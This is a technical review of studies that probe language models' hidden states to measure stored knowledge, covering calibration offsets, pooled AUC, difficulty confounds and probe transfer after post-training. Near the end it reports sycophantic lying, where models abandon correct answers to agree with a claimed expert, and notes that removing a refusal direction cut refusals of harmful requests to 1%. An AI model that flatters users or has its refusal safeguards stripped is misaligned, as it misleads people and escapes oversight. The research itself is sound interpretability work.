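An offset matters for model comparisons because it can depend heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Correcting each offset reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022.

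The ranking usually varied less than accuracy did. Phi-3.5-mini's margin AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968, while SmolLM2-1.7B's ranged from 0.60 to 0.82. In the other 30 combinations, the labels were arbitrary letters, such as B for a supported conclusion and A for an unsupported one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin AUC was 0.03, which means its margins separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but with the letters swapped. Changing the threshold cannot fix a reversed ranking, so accuracy stayed at about 50% after the correction.

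A few worked examples in the prompt can recentre the margins. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B four examples and compared its margins on the same 1,120 trials with and without them. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%, but the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The margins under the two prompts had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples changed the order of some trials without improving it much overall. A researcher who saw only the accuracies could easily conclude that the examples had taught the model logic.

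Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on its original margins could achieve that, so the reasoning probably added some computation. Comparing a model that reasons first with one that answers immediately would therefore mix any difference in stored knowledge with a difference in computation.

A threshold fitted on one prompt doesn't always work for another. Transferring the threshold between two phrasings gave accuracies of 77% to 83% when their offsets were similar, but only 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. Estimating the offset from a prompt with placeholder text instead of a real problem also failed, giving an accuracy of 55.9%. The correction has to be estimated separately for each model, using real examples in the same format as the test.

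The constant YES can arise without the later stage of training that rewards agreeable answers. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, from before instruction tuning, had the same problem, with a margin AUC of 0.91 and an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The base 4B model had an offset of only −0.2 and an accuracy of 91.4%. The two versions of the small model saw different prompt formats, so we can't tell from these figures whether tuning made its offset worse. When the tuned 0.6B model received the base model's prompt, its margin AUC dropped to 0.60, which is another case where format changed the ranking as well as the threshold.

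### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues propose three diagnoses for a model whose answers are no better than chance, depending on how the margin's AUC compares with the probe's.

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Read the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Similarly low | None at this stage |

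Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic test was mostly miscalibration. To test whether the method can also detect a real lack of knowledge, the researchers built a maze task in which an ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left". The model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone doesn't show whether the answer is correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

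The small model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, its margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which is the closest result in the study to a concealed answer. The 1.7B model's main problem was miscalibration. Its accuracy was 52.5%, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy to 70.9%.

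The evidence doesn't fully support the label "absent", since a linear probe may be too weak to find the answer. The boundaries between the diagnoses are also gradual, since the probe slightly outperforms the margin even where miscalibration dominates. On the logic test, the 95% interval for the 0.6B model's remaining gap was 0.057 to 0.096.

Villuri and colleagues treat that remainder as concealed knowledge, but some of it could come from the probe's labelled training and choice of layer. Many invalid conclusions are also implausible on their face, since 527 of the 600 reverse a statement from positive to negative or the other way round. A probe scored 0.817 without the premises and 0.962 with them. Plausibility explains much less of the probe's success on conclusions that only swap who did what. On these, it scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so it relied on more than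 the conclusion's wording.

The 4B model's mistakes also provide some evidence that its hidden states contain some information its answers don't use. The model misjudged 82 conclusions, and a probe trained on other proof structures got 63.4% of them right. That is better than chance, but those conclusions make up only 7% of the test.

### Why AUC can still depend on an offset

Adding an offset to the scores leaves AUC unchanged only if every example shares it. Many datasets combine several prompts, topics or styles, and a model's margins (or a probe's scores) can have a different offset for each of these groups. A pooled AUC compares examples across groups, so the different offsets affect the result.

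Suppose two equally large groups of prompts are each half positive and half negative, with a separation of 1.72 and an AUC of 0.888 in each, and every score in the second group is then raised by 3. A random pair of one positive and one negative example is equally likely to be any of the following four kinds.

| Positive from | Negative from | Chance of correct order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group | First group | 0.888 |
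| Second group | Second group | 0.888 |
| Second group | First group | Φ(4.72/√2) = 1.000 |
| First group | Second group | Φ(−1.28/√2) = 0.183 |

The average is 0.74. A second model with the same separation in both groups but no shift between them has a pooled AUC of 0.888. It would seem to know considerably more, although the two models rank the examples within each group equally well.

More groups can make the loss larger. If k groups are the same size and their offsets are so far apart that their scores never overlap, only 1/k of the pairs come from within a group. The offsets alone determine the order of the other pairs, and on average half of those are ranked correctly. The pooled AUC is then 0.5 + 0.388/k, or 0.54 for ten groups.

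An offset can also raise the AUC if the groups contain different shares of positive examples. Suppose 80% of the examples in the shifted group are positive, but only 20% in the unshifted group. Most pairs now compare a positive from the shifted group with a negative from the unshifted one, and the pooled AUC rises to 0.93. Part of that score comes from recognising the group. Calculating the AUC within each group and averaging the results avoids both distortions. Subtracting each group's mean score would work in the first example but not here, because the group with more positive examples should have a higher mean.

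### When the average probability stands in for knowledge

Some studies report the average probability a probe gives to correct answers, which depends on calibration even without pooling. Suppose a probe scores every correct answer 2 and every incorrect one −2. Its AUC is 1, and σ converts the score of 2 to a probability of 0.88. A stronger penalty on the weights might halve the scores to 1 and −1, which lowers the probability for correct answers to 0.73 but leaves the AUC at 1. A probe that gives every answer a probability of 0.88 would match the first probe's average probability for correct answers, even though it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

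Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used this kind of average to compare three sizes of OLMo 2, a model family with public training data. They wrote multiple-choice questions about common entities and about rare ones that appear only once in the training data. They conclude that the 7B model encodes rare facts with 84% "separability" but expresses only 54% of them. The 84% is the probe's mean probability for correct answers. It ignores the probabilities the probe gives to incorrect answers, so it can't measure how well the probe separates the two.

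A second classifier in the study does use the incorrect answers. It scores all four options from the model's hidden states and picks the option with the highest score, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its choice. The table gives all three measures as percentages.

| Model and facts | Model's accuracy | Mean probe probability | Classifier's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, common | 86.5 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
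| 7B, rare | 53.6 | 84.3 | 75.7 |
| 13B, common | 87.7 | 82.8 | 91.3 |
| 13B, rare | 60.9 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| 32B, common | 92.2 | 72.3 | 93.0 |
| 32B, rare | 68.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 |

Measured by mean probability, the 32B model encodes rare facts better than common ones by 12 points, but measured by the classifier, it encodes common facts better by almost 14. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the raw values of different measures aren't comparable, and they also compare ranks across conditions. But a change in the probe's calibration changes those ranks too.

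Their broader conclusion is better supported. For rare facts, the classifier is more accurate than the model's own answers by 22 points at 7B, 17 at 13B and 11 at 32B, so a gap remains and still narrows with size. Some of this gap could come from how Ye and colleagues measured accuracy. They averaged over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at random, which lowers the score when a model's answers vary. On rare facts, the 7B model's most frequent choice made up only 74% of its answers, compared with 93% on common ones.

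The classifier may also rely on more than stored facts. On questions about events after the model's release, which the model mostly could not have learned about, the classifier scored 52.9% at 7B, while the model scored 32.9%. This set included only questions that all three models had failed in open-ended form, but the gap was still about 20 points without that filter. The gap could come from differences in how plausible the options were. On another filtered set of recent questions, it was less than one point, so whatever the classifier used was not present in every set.

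Average probabilities are a poor basis for comparing what models know because calibration varies so much between models. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested 16 models on the same 7,731 facts and measured the average difference between each model's confidence and its accuracy, which was 0.08 for Gemma-7B and 0.30 for OPT-125M. Combining OPT-6.7B's predictions over five wordings of each fact reduced its difference from 0.154 to 0.024. The paper used the models' own probabilities rather than a probe's, but a probe's average probability needs the same calibration check.

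Comparing entire probability distributions can also show a gap when a probe and a model differ only in confidence. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option that the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model on every benchmark, for both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also measured the gap by KL divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 and a probe gives them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, both choose the first option, but the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the probe's is 0.25 nats.

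Even the accuracy gap could come partly from an offset. If a model has a fixed preference for option A, its scores need a correction for each letter, just as Qwen3-0.6B's scores needed one for YES. With four options, this requires fitting three numbers, since only the differences between the letters matter. The gap that remains after this correction is better evidence of knowledge that the model's answers don't express.

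### A gap that no threshold can explain

The factual study by Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, defines knowledge by comparing only answers to the same question. Adding a constant to all the scores for a question doesn't change these comparisons, even if the constant differs between questions. A misplaced threshold therefore can't produce the study's average gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

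One of their examples shows how far ranking and calibration can diverge. They asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table gives each candidate answer's probability of being generated, its P(True) and the probe's probability that it is correct.

| Candidate | Correct | Generation | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
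| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above the others, but it would reject all six at a threshold of 0.5, and its mean probability for the two correct ones is only 0.27. This perfect ranking would look like a failure by the measure in *LUMOS*.

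A bias that differs between answers to the same question can still affect the result. A model may rarely generate "Volvo Buses" because the name is long or unusual, even if it would recognise the answer as correct. Gekhman and colleagues correct one of their scores for length, but the other biases remain. The probe was also trained on labelled questions, unlike the output-based scores.

Recalibrating P(True) on those questions would not make the comparison fair, because it would not change the answers' ranking. A fairer baseline would train a small classifier on all three output-based scores and the answer's length, using the same labels as the probe. If this classifier closed most of the gap, the probe's advantage would have come mainly from its training.

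Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions, and halving the number of training questions made little difference, so the labels did not simply teach the probe the facts in the test. But they could have taught it something about the form of the answers. The correct training answers were the model's most direct responses, and each had to match the dataset's wording exactly. The incorrect ones were sampled with a lot of randomness, which can produce odd phrasing. For 64% of the test questions, the researchers had to add the dataset's own answer by hand because the model had not generated it. A probe that had partly learned to recognise tidy names would favour these added answers. Training a classifier on the text of the answers alone would show how much this matters.

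The comparison between Gemma and Llama depends heavily on how each model handled a single verification prompt, which asked for the letter A or B. The score from that prompt, P(True), was the best output-based score for every model and type of question, and it is the reason Llama's gap is so small. The other two scores left Llama much further behind its probe. Gemma has no system prompt, so the researchers merged the two parts of the instructions for it. If Gemma performed worse because of the merged prompt or the letters, its gap would be larger even if it had stored the same facts as Llama.

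In the study's other main result, Llama gains more than Gemma, although Gemma's gap in the ranking of pairs is four times Llama's. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used the probe to select one, which raised Gemma's accuracy from 22.7% to 23.7% and Llama's from 22.1% to 25.4%. When they added the correct answer wherever the model had failed to generate it, accuracy was 27.6% for Gemma and 34.5% for Llama.

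## What goes wrong when each model is graded on its own answers?

When the label is "this model answered correctly", two models get different labels on the same questions, so their probes have different tasks. Even if neither model knows more than the other, one task can be easier because the model's mistakes are more obvious, because the probe can predict from the question which answers will be wrong, or because the grader makes fewer errors that affect the probe's score.

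### Different mistakes, different scores

Suppose a probe scores two models' correct answers the same way, and each model makes both obvious and subtle mistakes. The probe separates correct answers from obvious mistakes with an AUC of 0.95 and from subtle ones with an AUC of 0.65. Each model's overall AUC is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

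| Model | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Overall AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71 |

Model A leads by 0.18 although the probes are equally sensitive to each kind of mistake.

Probes detect some kinds of mistakes much better than others. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave two models 12,293 factual prompts and sorted their mistakes by how strongly each depended on the subject of the prompt. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an "associated" mistake, because the model has learned a strong link between the two. A wrong guess at the birthplace of somebody the model knows nothing about is "unassociated". Probes on the last token separated correct answers from unassociated mistakes with an AUC of 0.93 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.92 for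 Mistral-7B. For associated mistakes, the AUCs were only 0.69 and 0.63. Some of this drop comes from how the categories were defined, since the researchers called a mistake associated if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did.

The mix of mistakes depends on how popular the subjects of the questions are. The published shares imply that associated mistakes made up about 1% of LLaMA's mistakes on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular ones. Given the AUCs above, this change alone would lower the overall AUC from 0.93 to 0.86. A model that learned many rare facts would mostly stop making unassociated mistakes, so its AUC could fall even though it knew more.

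A probe trained on correctness may also track what the model believes. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports that directions fitted to correctness labels often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers it rejected. A low AUC could then mean that a model has more misconceptions, which would be a real difference in what it has learned, but finding that difference would require examining the mistakes.

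### Question difficulty

Cheang and colleagues also tried to detect mistakes using only the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. This method reached an AUC of 0.87 for LLaMA's unassociated mistakes, so a probe could do well just by recognising obscure subjects. More generally, a probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly from the question's difficulty, without detecting anything about the answer.

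*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each, where the AUC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 for each question separately. This can happen if nine answers to the first question and one answer to the second are right, and every answer to the first question gets the same high score while every answer to the second gets the same low one. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 81 and lower in one, and the other 18 are ties, which count as half.

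Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the pooled AUC as a weighted average:

AUC_pooled = λ × AUC_within + (1 − λ) × AUC_between

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question, which is 0.18 in the example. A score that depends only on the question has an AUC_within of exactly 0.5. Many studies collect only one answer per question, which makes λ zero, so even a very high AUC can't show that the probe detected anything beyond difficulty.

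Problem difficulty alone can produce scores like those published for probes. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 attempts at mathematical problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, based on the other attempts at the same problem. The AUC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Published probes on reasoning models score between 0.79 and 0.95.

This matters for comparisons because difficulty predicts some models' successes better than others'. If model A always solves the same half of the problems and model B has a 50% chance on every problem, both have an accuracy of 50%. But a score based only on the problem can reach an AUC of 1 for A and can't exceed 0.5 for B. Bulut found a similar contrast between two small models without using their hidden states. Predictions from only each problem's text, topic and human difficulty rating had an AUC of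 1.0 for Gemma-4 E4B and 0.69 to 0.73 for Ministral-3 3B. The Gemma tests had only 16 and 11 examples, so the exact figures mean little.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The direct way to remove difficulty as a confound is to collect several attempts at each problem and compute the AUC within each problem. The usual average of these AUCs includes only problems with both right and wrong attempts, because AUC compares right attempts with wrong ones.

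Bulut tested a probe that reads a reasoning model's hidden states after the model has written just four tokens. On 128 mathematical problems, the pooled AUC was 0.849, close to a published result. When the same probe was used to compare attempts at the same problem, its AUC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527) on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. It had evidently learned which problems were hard. A probe trained on differences between attempts at the same problem was also at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. The hidden states therefore contain some information about individual attempts, but in this model it was weak at the start of the response and concentrated in a few problems.

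*A Heckler in the Hidden State* found a much stronger signal in finished code. It studied diffusion language models, which write a program by filling in and revising many positions over several passes, and labeled each program right or wrong using unit tests. The researchers subtracted each problem's mean hidden state and kept all attempts at a problem in the same data split, so the probe had to rank attempts at problems it had not seen.

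For the diffusion model DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had a within-problem AUC of 0.842, and a score based on the model's uncertainty about its tokens did almost as well, at 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and the model's confidence 0.703. Surface style can't explain all of the probe's success, because a probe still separated passing from failing programs after small edits, such as changing < to <=, with AUCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks.

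The gap between 0.842 and 0.677 is poor evidence that the two models differ. DiffuCoder's score comes from 95 attempts at 19 problems and Qwen's from 448 attempts at 56 problems. A problem counts only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, so a stronger model's score tends to come from harder problems. A comparison should use problems on which both models have mixed results.

Comparing answers to the same question also fails to control for the form of the response. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe compared pairs of unfinished attempts at the same question and ranked the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of pairs. A classifier that read only the text did nearly as well, scoring 0.719 to the probe's 0.740 on held-out pairs. In most pairs, the final answer appeared earlier in the wrong attempt. In the pairs where it didn't,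 the probe was right only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

Researchers who have only one attempt per question can at least compare questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) grouped questions by how many of three other models solved them, and its confidence estimate still ranked attempts well above chance within these groups. This grouping controls for difficulty that the models share, but not for questions that are hard for only one model.

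### Self-probes and external probes

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested whether hidden states contain information about this model-specific difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotPotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). A self-probe used a model's hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether that model would answer correctly. An external probe predicted the first model's correctness from the hidden state of another model that had read the same question. The external models included an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions.

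The table gives the self-probe's lead over the best external probe, as a difference in AUC averaged over layers.

| Test questions | Factual | Mathematical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | −0.012 to +0.021 | −0.025 to 0.000 |
| Only those where the models disagree | +0.015 to +0.034 | −0.060 to +0.012 |

Across the full set of questions, only Gemma's self-probes had a clear lead, and only on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' successes, so they may simply represent questions better.

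Ashuach and colleagues attribute the lack of a general advantage to agreement between the models. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detects whether Llama will succeed is also good at predicting whether Qwen will. To remove this effect, the researchers kept the trained probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Self-probes then led in all nine factual comparisons but had no consistent lead in mathematics. The GSM1K result is imprecise because the models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. On MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 questions, self-probes trailed slightly.

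The paper's figure of about 5% for the factual advantage is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 closed 6.8% of that distance, which implies AUCs of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the external one. On all TriviaQA questions, the same calculation gives Gemma's self-probe an AUC of about 0.75, so most of that score reflects information that another model's hidden states also contain. Names and nouns account for much of the score, since the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance when the models read only these parts of each factual question.

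The disagreement test may penalise external probes as well as remove their advantage. An external probe learns from questions on which the models mostly agree, so it may rely on signs that the external model will succeed. Where the models disagree, the target model is right exactly when the external model is wrong, so those signs predict that the target will fail. If the signs rank the external model's successes on these questions with an AUC of 0.55, they rank the target's with an AUC of 0.45. A self-probe at chance would then lead by 0.05, more than any lead in the table.

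Ashuach and colleagues didn't retrain the probes on disagreements, because an external probe could then learn to detect its own model's success and reverse the prediction. They also considered whether the self-probes did better only because these questions are harder, but argue that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes got worse by more. However, a reversed signal would also hurt the external probes more, so this argument doesn't rule out that explanation.

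The embedding model provides better evidence because it has no right or wrong answers of its own that could mislead a probe, and the self-probes beat it too on factual disagreements. But it may represent facts less well, since the self-probes already had a small lead over it on the full factual sets. A fairer test would use equal numbers of questions that both models got right, both got wrong, only the target got right and only the external model got right. Whether the external model was right would then not help or hurt predictions of whether the target was right.

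### Questions about events after the training cutoff

A probe can also use dates as a shortcut. A model usually can't know about events after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. If a test combines easy older questions with questions about later events, a probe can predict most mistakes by detecting recent years. Two models with different cutoffs would also get different labels, even if they learned their training data equally well.

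*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) addressed this by adding obscure questions from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known older questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events, so it was no longer likely to be correct just because a question predated the cutoff.

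Kazei also required each probe to beat the strongest of four classifiers that used only the prompt: its words, numerical features such as length and year, its subject area and the question's category. By this standard, Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states contributed little. The correctness probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than the best prompt classifier's on all questions, 3.0 points higher on older questions and 2.5 points lower on obscure ones. All three differences were within the variation between splits of the data.

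This requirement applies even when researchers compute the labels from hidden states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that classifiers given only the input predicted such labels as well as the models did.

Hidden states contributed much more in Llama 3.2 3B. On PopQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its probe beat the best prompt classifier by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. But refusals counted as wrong answers, and Llama refused 62.9% of the questions while Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%, so part of the Llama probe's task was to predict refusals. Without refusals, Llama's margin was still 20.8 points, so refusals explain only about a sixth of the original margin.

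Kazei suggests that Llama's training may have made its correctness signal clearer, because the developers taught Llama 3 models to refuse questions that the models tended to answer confidently but wrongly. The Qwen and Llama families differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. Removing refusals also leaves only the questions Llama answered, where its mix of mistakes may differ from Qwen's. Even if the remaining gap is real, it shows that Llama's hidden states distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly, not that Llama knows more facts. On Kazei's own benchmark, Llama, Gemma and Qwen3-1.7B all scored between 30% and 32%.

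### Grading errors and unequal accuracy

A grader that is equally reliable for every model can still lower one model's AUC more than another's. Let a be the share of answers graded right that are really wrong, and b the share of answers graded wrong that are really right. If the grading errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, then

observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

Suppose that the true AUC is 0.90 for two models and that the grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

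| Model's true accuracy | a | b | Observed AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% | 0.77 |

The more accurate model's AUC is 0.09 lower. It makes so few mistakes that correct answers rejected by the grader make up almost a third of its answers marked wrong. Grading errors that depend on an answer's form, such as those of the keyword rule described earlier, can instead raise the AUC.

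Errors of this size are realistic. An automated check of 400 of Kazei's reference answers flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous, although nobody verified the check. Ashuach and colleagues marked a factual answer right if an accepted name appeared anywhere in a response of at most 32 tokens. This rule could give credit for a name the model mentioned only to reject it, or mark a model wrong because a long introduction used up the tokens before it reached the answer.

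Unequal accuracy also affects the precision of the AUC estimates. With 1,000 questions and an AUC of 0.85, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.012 for a model with 500 mistakes and 0.020 for one with 50. The second model's probe also has fewer mistakes to learn from. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model makes the probes more comparable, but the models may still make different kinds of mistakes.

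Combining several models' answers in one dataset also makes it possible to predict success better than chance just by recognising the stronger model. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that used each model's ability but treated every task as equally difficult had an AUC of 0.715.

### Shared questions and candidate answers

Most of these problems disappear if both models read the same questions with the same right and wrong candidate answers. The labels then don't depend on either model's performance, so both probes have the same mix of mistakes, the same grading errors and the same numbers of right and wrong answers. Comparing only candidates for the same question also removes the effect of question difficulty.

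The source of the wrong candidates can still favour one model. If they are all model A's mistakes, many will be answers to which A assigns a high probability, and B's probe may reject them more easily. Suppose A's probe separates right answers from A's mistakes with an AUC of 0.70 and from B's mistakes with an AUC of 0.90, while B's probe scores 0.90 on A's mistakes and 0.70 on B's. Using only A's mistakes would put B ahead by 0.20, and using only B's would put A ahead by 0.20. With equal numbers of mistakes from each model, both probes would score 0.80.

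## What does a changed probe score mean after further training?

A base model, trained only to predict text, usually has the same architecture and tokeniser as the chat model that its developer trains from it. Researchers can also give both models the same statements and labels, so comparing them avoids several of the confounds described earlier. But further training can still change a probe's score by adding or removing information stored in the model. It can also change the score without changing what is stored, by rotating the direction that encodes the information, moving the information to another layer or token, or changing how the model handles the prompt format.

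### Rotated, moved or lost

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. In the base model, the first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 if the statement names a European country and −1 if it doesn't. A probe with direction (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate. Further training rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| Statement | Before | After | Old probe's score after | Refitted probe's score after |
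| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Hanoi is in Poland (false) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Chicago is in Canada (false) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

Before the turn, the old probe had an AUC of 1. Afterwards it ranks one of the four pairs correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on two, so its AUC is 0.5. It now detects whether the country is European, giving European countries lower scores. Refitting the probe gives the direction (0, 1) and an AUC of 1, so the training removed no information about truth.

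If the training had instead set the truth coordinate to 0 for every statement, both probes would score 0.5. Even then, the information could remain at another layer or token, or reappear with a different prompt format, as the tuned Qwen3-0.6B's ranking did in the logic test above.

| Cause | Transferred probe | Refitted probe, same layer and token | What restores the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
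| Direction rotated | Falls | Holds | Refitting |
| Information moved | Falls | Falls | Refitting at another layer or token |
| Format suits the other version | May fall | May fall | A different prompt format |
| Information lost | Falls | Falls | Nothing |

Loss is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can try every layer, token, format and type of probe.

### Truth probes before and after post-training

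Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained mass-mean truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to two models trained from it. One had been trained only on example responses, while the other, Meta's Instruct model, had gone through every stage of post-training. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives probe accuracies on the Instruct model in per cent.

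| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the Instruct model, the base model's probes did between 2.3 points worse and 3.8 points better than the Instruct model's own probes, and slightly better on average. The differences were even smaller for the other tuned model. In steering, adding the base model's truth direction to the tuned models' hidden states changed their verdicts about as much as adding their own directions did.

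The base probe scored almost 15 points higher on the Instruct model's city statements than on the base model's. The rise could come from a threshold offset instead of a better ranking of true statements above false ones, because the formula that Du and colleagues give for the probe has no constant term. The higher score therefore may not mean that the Instruct model knows more geography.

The researchers also swapped hidden states between versions of the model. States from the base model almost always had the intended effect in the tuned models, but states from the tuned models often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones. A probe trained on a tuned model could therefore rely on features that the base model lacks, so its transfer to the base model needs a separate test.

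The refusal direction in Llama's base model did not transfer to its Instruct model. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction reduced it only to 95%. So even if a truth probe transfers between two models, other probes may not.

### Why transfer to sycophantic lies got worse

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on true and false claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. To collect examples, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the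 expert's answer as a lie, and paired each lie with an honest case in which the expert preferred the model's original answer.

In the base versions of Llama's 8B and 70B models, the probes detected these lies with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUC was 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model.

Both findings can be true because the two studies transferred probes in different ways. Du and colleagues trained a probe on one model and tested it on another, using similar factual statements. Ying and colleagues tested each probe on the same model it was trained on, but with a different kind of falsehood. Post-training could leave the direction for factual truth unchanged while turning the direction for sycophantic lying away from it.

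The turn would not have to be large. Suppose both classes have spherical normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are s standard deviations apart. A probe along the best direction then has an AUC of Φ(s/√2), and a probe at an angle θ to it has an AUC of Φ(s cos θ/√2). If the best direction for sycophantic lying gives an AUC of 0.95 in every model, a transferred AUC of 0.74 implies an angle of 67 degrees, and AUCs of 0.62 and 0.59 imply 79 and 82 degrees. A turn of 12 to 15 degrees would therefore be enough to explain the drop.

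The chat model still had the information. In the 70B chat model, a probe trained on sycophantic lying scored above 0.95 on new examples of it, and a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying did well on each of them. A low score for the transferred probe here means the direction it learned from facts misses sycophantic lies, although another direction detects them.

In two pairs of Qwen models, the drop from base to chat appeared only when the researchers strengthened the penalty on the probe's weights. Which examples count as lies depends on which answers a model changes, so if each version supplied its own examples, the base and chat probes were tested on different ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the new geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but a difference in geometry alone doesn't establish that it causes the sycophancy.

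### Rotation with little loss

Distillation is further training on text written by a stronger model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes still work after distillation. The probes detected harmful requests, not truth. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process, use the same alarming words as unsafe ones. Tsatsos then applied the probe to two models trained from that base, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the instruction-tuned model released by the base model's developer.

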